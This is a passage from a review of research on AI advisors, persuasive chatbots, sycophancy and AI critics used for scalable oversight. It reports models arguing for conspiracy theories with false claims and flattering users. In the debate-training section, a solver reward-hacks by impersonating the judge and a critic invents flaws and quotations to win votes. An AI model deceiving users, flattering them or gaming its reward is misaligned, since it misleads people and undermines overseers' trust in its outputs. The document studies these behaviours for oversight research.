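If an advisor always objects, the fact that it objects is no evidence that a decision is wrong. It can therefore improve decisions only through the content of its objections or by making people think again. To separate these effects, researchers could record people's first judgments on questions with known answers, then randomly assign each person to receive a plain request to think again, the AI's best objection, or an equally long and fluent objection without the relevant facts.

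The invented figures below show what each explanation might predict. Each cell gives the rate of helpful switches, then the rate of harmful ones.

| Source of the effect | Request to think again | Best objection | Objection without the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 5% / 5% | 40% / 10% | 5% / 5% |
| Thinking again | 25% / 10% | 25% / 10% | 25% / 10% |
| Pressure to change | 5% / 5% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |

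If a devil's advocate helps simply by making people think again, a designer could replace it with a short prompt, such as an instruction to consider the opposite. If the content of its arguments matters, the advocate needs relevant facts and users need to be able to judge them. No study described here compares these two possibilities. Han and Martelaro's study comes closest, but it did not measure accuracy.

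Even an objector that helps people tell right from wrong can make them less accurate overall. If w is the share of first judgments that are wrong, and h and m are the rates of helpful and harmful switches, then

change in accuracy = w × h − (1 − w) × m

If a devil's advocate leads people to correct 25% of their wrong judgments (h) and abandon 10% of their correct ones (m), someone who is wrong 40% of the time gains 4 percentage points in accuracy. Someone who is wrong only 10% of the time loses 6.5 points, because nearly all the objections are to correct judgments. The break-even error rate is about 29%.

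The same problem arises when the advocate opposes an AI. RiskComp was wrong in about 44% of the cases in the experiment, so an advocate that always objected had many mistakes to challenge. If the AI were right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 objections would be to correct recommendations. An advocate that objected only when it found a serious fault would avoid many of these, and the lack of an objection would be some evidence that the recommendation was correct.

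## Chatbots that argue against a user's belief

A chatbot can ask what someone believes and why, then answer those reasons with evidence, whereas an AI devil's advocate objects to whatever a group prefers, often without relevant facts. Researchers have mostly tested such chatbots on conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists thought evidence would hardly affect these beliefs because they met emotional or social needs.

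### The conspiracy-belief experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested that view in two experiments with American adults:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher.
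3. A random treatment group discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their reasons and rating and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that it was false. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. Conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.
4. Everyone rated the statement again. People in the first experiment did so twice more, after 10 days and after two months.

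In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 14.7). About 27% of the treatment group in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief did not rise significantly over the next two months. Belief also fell among people who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview, though by less.

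These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correction. In June 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Phelan explains that the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public data. In September the researchers posted corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still put the reduction in belief at about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

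According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. The experiments therefore show how people respond to good evidence against a belief that is usually wrong, but not whether they would have resisted bad evidence.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The conversations were factual, polite and personal, and people may have considered the machine neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out which of these features mattered. Most versions of the conversation changed one feature of the original.

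| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
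| Original conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. The other features may still contribute, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect a loss only if it exceeded half the effect.

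PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* describes a similar pattern in a wider set of studies, where checking specific claims worked better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. But facts may not be the only way to change people's beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found no significant difference between AI conversations tailored to people's information and those tailored to their values.

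How much the source matters is less clear. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by almost 11 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations still worked when participants took the AI for a person. By contrast, *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the messages but some participants thought a person had written them. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many thought arguing was pointless because the machine's opinion was fixed.

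*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports the same for short warnings. These results are compatible with the table, where the fall was 1.8 points smaller with the disclosure than in the original conversation and, given the uncertainty in that estimate, could be up to 6 points smaller. Both studies also concerned political opinions, which facts are less able to settle.

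The method needs evidence, which can be scarce just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) nevertheless found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. When investigators had already established facts about the attacker and his motives, as in the Kirk case, the AI relied heavily on them.

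### Do corrections backfire?

The conspiracy experiments found no sign that, on average, chatbots backfire with the most committed users by strengthening the belief they were meant to weaken. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell at every level of initial conviction, including the highest fifth. Hopkins and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, and belief fell most among the strongest deniers. This doesn't mean they were easier to persuade, since people at the top of a scale have more room to move down, but it makes a general backfire among committed believers unlikely. Because these results are averages, a few people could still have become more convinced.

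Researchers disagree about whether corrections work against scientific misinformation, partly because they define success differently. A meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín concluded that corrections had on average failed, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a strict definition of debunking, under which a correction has to show that the misconception is false and not merely reduce belief in it. Even the disputed estimate suggests that any average backfire effect would be small, since the interval barely extends below zero. Like Guess and Coppock's experiments on the death penalty, this evidence suggests that a correction is more likely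 to have too little effect than to backfire.

### The same conversation in favour of a false belief

If people move this readily towards an AI's position, they may do so even when the AI is wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model randomly instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so participants who came to believe their theory more were nearly always moving away from the truth.

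| Model | Change when arguing against the theory | Change when arguing for it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | −11.0 | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82% |

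With either of the first two models, the average change was about the same size in both directions, so on average these conversations failed to make people change their minds more when the contrary evidence was right. In the first experiment, however, large changes were more common towards the truth. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

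An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. GPT-4o did not comply in 15% of the conversations where it was told to support the theory truthfully, often arguing against the theory instead. When it did comply, it still convinced some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim would not protect a user from this, because every claim could be true.

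The developer's choices also mattered. Like the last three models in the table, GPT-5.2 had permission to invent evidence. But it argued against the conspiracy in most of the conversations where it was told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

The damage was reversible, at least immediately afterward. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, then used another instance of it to correct the false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points and ended below where it had started. An ordinary user would get no such correction unless someone noticed the error.

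People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. People may want to be surer of a claim before endorsing it publicly. If so, belief ratings overstate how far the AI convinced them.

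### What makes an AI persuasive

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British political issues. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people who could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave about 15 pence more after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

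The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's. The limit reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This is a correlation across a small number of groups, so it doesn't prove that adding claims changes minds. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

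These results complicate the advice to give people facts. Making many claims may persuade people partly because nobody can check them all during a conversation. Shorter answers would leave users less to check. In *Just the Facts*, they halved the AI's words and cut its claims by a third without measurably weakening the effect, but the much tighter limit in Hackenburg's study reduced persuasion by about 4 points.

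When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conspiracy study found no decline, but it followed people for only two months and measured beliefs about matters of fact.

Outside an experiment, people may also never have a conversation in which a chatbot challenges their belief. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent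 to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot probably had few chances to argue, since someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy. The comparison therefore does not show that an open message is more persuasive than a covert one. The lesson for designers is that a brief aside is unlikely to change a settled view. The user has to spend some time on the contrary evidence, which participants in persuasion experiments are paid to do.

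### Sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. This is the opposite mistake to objecting to everything, but it makes the assistant's agreement similarly uninformative. The psychologist in the first section is 80% sure that a patient can wait and consults an advisor that is right 75% of the time. If the advisor is honest, its agreement should raise the psychologist's confidence to 92%. If it withholds half of its disagreements and agrees instead, its agreement should raise that confidence only to 85%, and it will object to 37.5% of the psychologist's mistakes instead of 75%. A psychologist who doesn't know about the change will be corrected less often and will be overconfident when the advisor agrees.

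Repetition alone can lead some models to affirm a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. A test that asks each question only once would miss these reversals.

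Experiments that assign an AI to support or oppose a user's view give mixed results on whether support makes the user more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The weakening conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the strengthening ones did not raise it. But in the conspiracy experiments, a supportive AI raised belief considerably. Those participants had started out unsure, whereas people with a firm political opinion may have had little room to become more confident. If so, a sycophantic advisor does the most harm to users who are still making up their minds. The political study could not measure accuracy because its questions had no agreed answers.

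People also tend to prefer the AI that takes their side. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the supportive AI's arguments as stronger than the opposing AI's (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with it. They considered the two equally unbiased, although the supportive AI made more than twice as large a share of false claims. Ratings differed similarly in the second experiment. However, in a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper, the opposing AI received the higher ratings, which conflicts with the paper's own summary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people also trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

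### How training on approval produces it

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this scheme changes the odds of giving answer A instead of B as follows:

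odds after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose that, 60% of the time, mistaken users prefer an answer that agrees with them. The difference in scores is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot initially agreed with 10% of such mistakes and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58, and the chatbot ends up agreeing with more than 85% of them. Training can thus turn users' mild preference into a strong tendency to agree without anyone intending it, and the users who gave the ratings may never learn that they were wrong.

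In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. The company concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

Developers now give models written guidance on this. In its 2025 guidelines, OpenAI told its models not to flatter users or change the facts in an answer to suit how a question was phrased. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to avoid sycophancy and empty validation, and to influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The truthful version of GPT-4o still won people over to conspiracy theories in this way. Written guidance does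 not guarantee the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

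## AI critics that look for flaws in a model's answer

Another weakness of training on approval is that raters cannot penalise mistakes they do not notice. A critic is a model that points out flaws in its own or another model's answer. It gives evidence against an AI's output, whereas the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments gave users evidence against their own beliefs. Critics are one approach to scalable oversight, the set of methods that let people or weaker models judge the work of more capable AI systems.

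During training, a critic can help raters decide which answers to reward. After release, it can show users what may be wrong with an answer. A critic that works well for one purpose may not suit the other.

### Flaws that people miss in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list the flaws in summaries. People who could use or edit up to eight of the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

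Some of those extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms from readers with help to be valid, compared with 73% from readers without it. The critic made readers more thorough without making their criticisms much less accurate, although the writers judged more than a quarter invalid either way.

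A model may also detect a flaw without stating it. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model estimated the probability that each summary was flawed. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged how serious the stated flaws were. The estimates led to better choices, and this gap did not shrink in larger models, so the models apparently had information about quality that they left out of their critiques. But an estimate can also draw on clues that don't belong in a critique, such as a careless writing style. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques worked better than the estimates.

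### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They did it in these steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
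3. Contractors compared the critiques. They rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial complaints or invented bugs.
4. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Inserting bugs first matters because contractors may struggle to judge a critique if they do not know what is wrong with the code. When the researchers skipped this step, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated tests.

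In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files from a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this mistake but exaggerated several lesser problems in the same review.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When the code instead contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and a person had already found, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to a person's 63% of the time.

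People working with CriticGPT could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. These joint reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than reviews by people working alone. They had fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by people alone. People helped mainly by removing bad criticism rather than finding more bugs.

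### Thorough critics invent more flaws

McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught more bugs when they made more claims, but they also invented more. To control this, their system generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which balance would help raters most. The invented example below shows this tradeoff for 100 answers, 20 of which contain a flaw.

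| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers criticised | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Sound answers criticised | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Share of criticised answers that are flawed | 60% | 36% |

The best balance changes as the model under review improves. If only two answers in 100 were flawed, about 11% of the cautious critic's objections would concern a flawed answer. A critic that was useful for one model could therefore raise mostly false alarms about its successor, even if the critic had not changed.

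The main CriticGPT tests provide little evidence about harmful switches, because the code in them contained known bugs. An experiment on difficult competition problems was more relevant. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either, and critiques of both programs did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, since the team had generated many programs and chosen pairs that were hard to tell apart.

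Results on ordinary ChatGPT training data were more encouraging. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, then asked people to review the ones where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, compared with 6% when a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique. The critic helped people find mistakes, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged did not get a much lower rating, and some reviewers may have accepted invented flaws.

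### A code reviewer that makes fewer comments

OpenAI took a more cautious approach when it released a code reviewer to the public. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted it to make comments that maximise

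P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only 4 minutes, the comment is not worth making even if it is certain to be right.

Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and letting it run code helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. It can check whether a suspected problem is real before reporting it, just as the alert software in the earlier hospital example checked a patient's potassium level.

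The reviewer commented on 36% of the proposed changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Both response rates are much higher than those for most drug-interaction alerts but, like override rates, they do not measure how often the comments were right.

Codex and its reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. As the reviewer got less computing time, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

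OpenAI does not use this reviewer unchanged to provide rewards in training, where catching as many errors as possible matters more and false alarms do not annoy anyone.

### When the judge is also a model

In the next two studies, a model judges whether an answer is correct, so they do not show how people respond to critics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model solved a problem and defended its answer, while a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the problem, the answer and both sets of arguments. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the strong model defends the answer it thinks is right and there is no critic.

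The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the times it gave it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

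The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of just summarising the arguments.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
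| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. The critics therefore changed verdicts more often when the contrary evidence was right.

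Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not benefit, so the study cannot show whether one would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, instead described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

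Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further arguments made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough if the critic has not been trained to win arguments.

### Critics that learn to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a critic during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge provides the rewards. The main weakness of RLAIF is reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

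The researchers trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

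Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. It learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near that level.

| Source of rewards | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
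| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
| Model judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones. It raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy lasted as training continued. That matters more because, on tasks without known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

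Training did not make the critic honest, however, because it rewarded criticism that persuaded the judge, whether or not the criticism was true. If the critic admits that a correct solution is correct and all eight votes go to the solver, it gets nothing, but if it invents a flaw that wins two votes, it gets 0.25. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did so. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

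When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, perhaps because their critics had not learned to bluff.

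A stronger judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that models trained against reasoning judges in 2026 learned to produce misleading answers that stronger judges also scored highly.

### What word limits prevent

In early tests without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones, though the critic could still reason privately at any length.

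The limits kept training stable but also restricted honest criticism. A critic can say in one sentence that step 4 divides by zero, but showing that a solution has counted some arrangements twice may require a full recount, and a 50-word summary of it would give the judge little to check. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how many real flaws the critic could not explain within the limits.

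In another experiment, a critic was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, a reward that requires known answers. The critic improved slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

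Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they discard it and keep only the solver's first answer. An advisor's users would read the criticism, so they could switch to a worse answer because of flaws the critic invented. A critic trained only to win would therefore be a poor advisor, even if it had helped to train a good solver.

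### How models respond to evidence against their own answers

An advisor could also reconsider its own answer when someone presents contrary evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this well. The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. In half of the conditions, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it.

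Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were random, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. But seeing its first answer also made the model more confident in it, without any new evidence.

Models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an independent adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 56%, so it should keep its answer. A model that overreacts to disagreement may drop it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed both tendencies, so a model can cling to an answer when nobody objects yet abandon it too readily when someone does.

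These models are now old, and questions about latitudes offer little opportunity to check evidence. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that newer models differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 kept checking answers for itself when a critic was present, whereas gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped. Models also differed greatly in the previous section's experiment with repeated false statements.

An advisor asked to report evidence against its own conclusion should do more than reread its answer and say whether it is still confident. A designer could give the question and the relevant sources to a fresh copy of the model, have it answer without seeing the first answer, and then have it compare the two. This would keep the first answer from influencing the second, though both copies could still make the same errors. The model should also be free to report that it found no serious flaw, unlike a devil's advocate,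 who has to object every time.

Users should be careful about treating a model's retraction as proof of a mistake. Suppose a model withdraws 60% of its wrong answers when a user objects, but also 40% of its right ones. A user who was 80% sure of an answer before the model withdrew it should still be about 73% sure. Developers can measure these two rates by challenging right and wrong answers with the same objection, then check whether adding real evidence to the objection widens the difference between them.

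## Checking an AI answer one has already seen

People who check an AI's answer have usually read it first, and this can affect how they interpret whatever they find. Recchia and colleagues studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The researchers wrote or reworded them so that a web search would not bring up the solution. For each question, participants went through four steps:

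1. They gave the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). About half of the participants also read six questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.
3. They gave their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

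Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right and those without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research. Someone who did no research and copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

By the end, participants had moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But the research itself raised their average confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

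Their comments suggest why. Many took finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One person who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another, who could not settle a legal question, wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

As with the missing signs of India's nuclear tests, finding no contradiction is strong evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a participant is 75% sure that GPT-4 is right, and that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 20% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. If the participant finds nothing, their confidence should rise only to 79%. If the research exposed 80% of wrong answers instead, their confidence should rise to 94%. *Human-LLM Deliberation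 as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper on people checking a model's claims, bases its guarantees on two similar quantities: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

The example also shows why the rise in confidence is a bad sign. Even with the weaker search, the one in five participants who found a contradiction to a wrong answer should become only 23% confident in that answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore have fallen from 75% to about 68%, even though most people found nothing, but in the experiment it rose.

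Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the web pages people found may also have misled them. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and an unbiased person might also have answered those wrongly after searching. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some people to do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

A separate group of ten people, not randomly assigned, worked without AI. This group also got 73% right, but its scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to tell.

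### Suggestions that checked the wrong things

Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. They thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In surgery, 10 of the 18 suggestions were useful, compared with 4 of 18 in Lojban. Every question had at least one useful suggestion, but participants could not tell which suggestions were useful.

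In one Lojban question, participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up both words, but it also suggested checking whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so the result could not favour either one. Someone who did this check and found GPT-4 was right might still have trusted the rest of its answer more. GPT-4 chose the right option here, but the same kind of check could make a wrong answer look sound.

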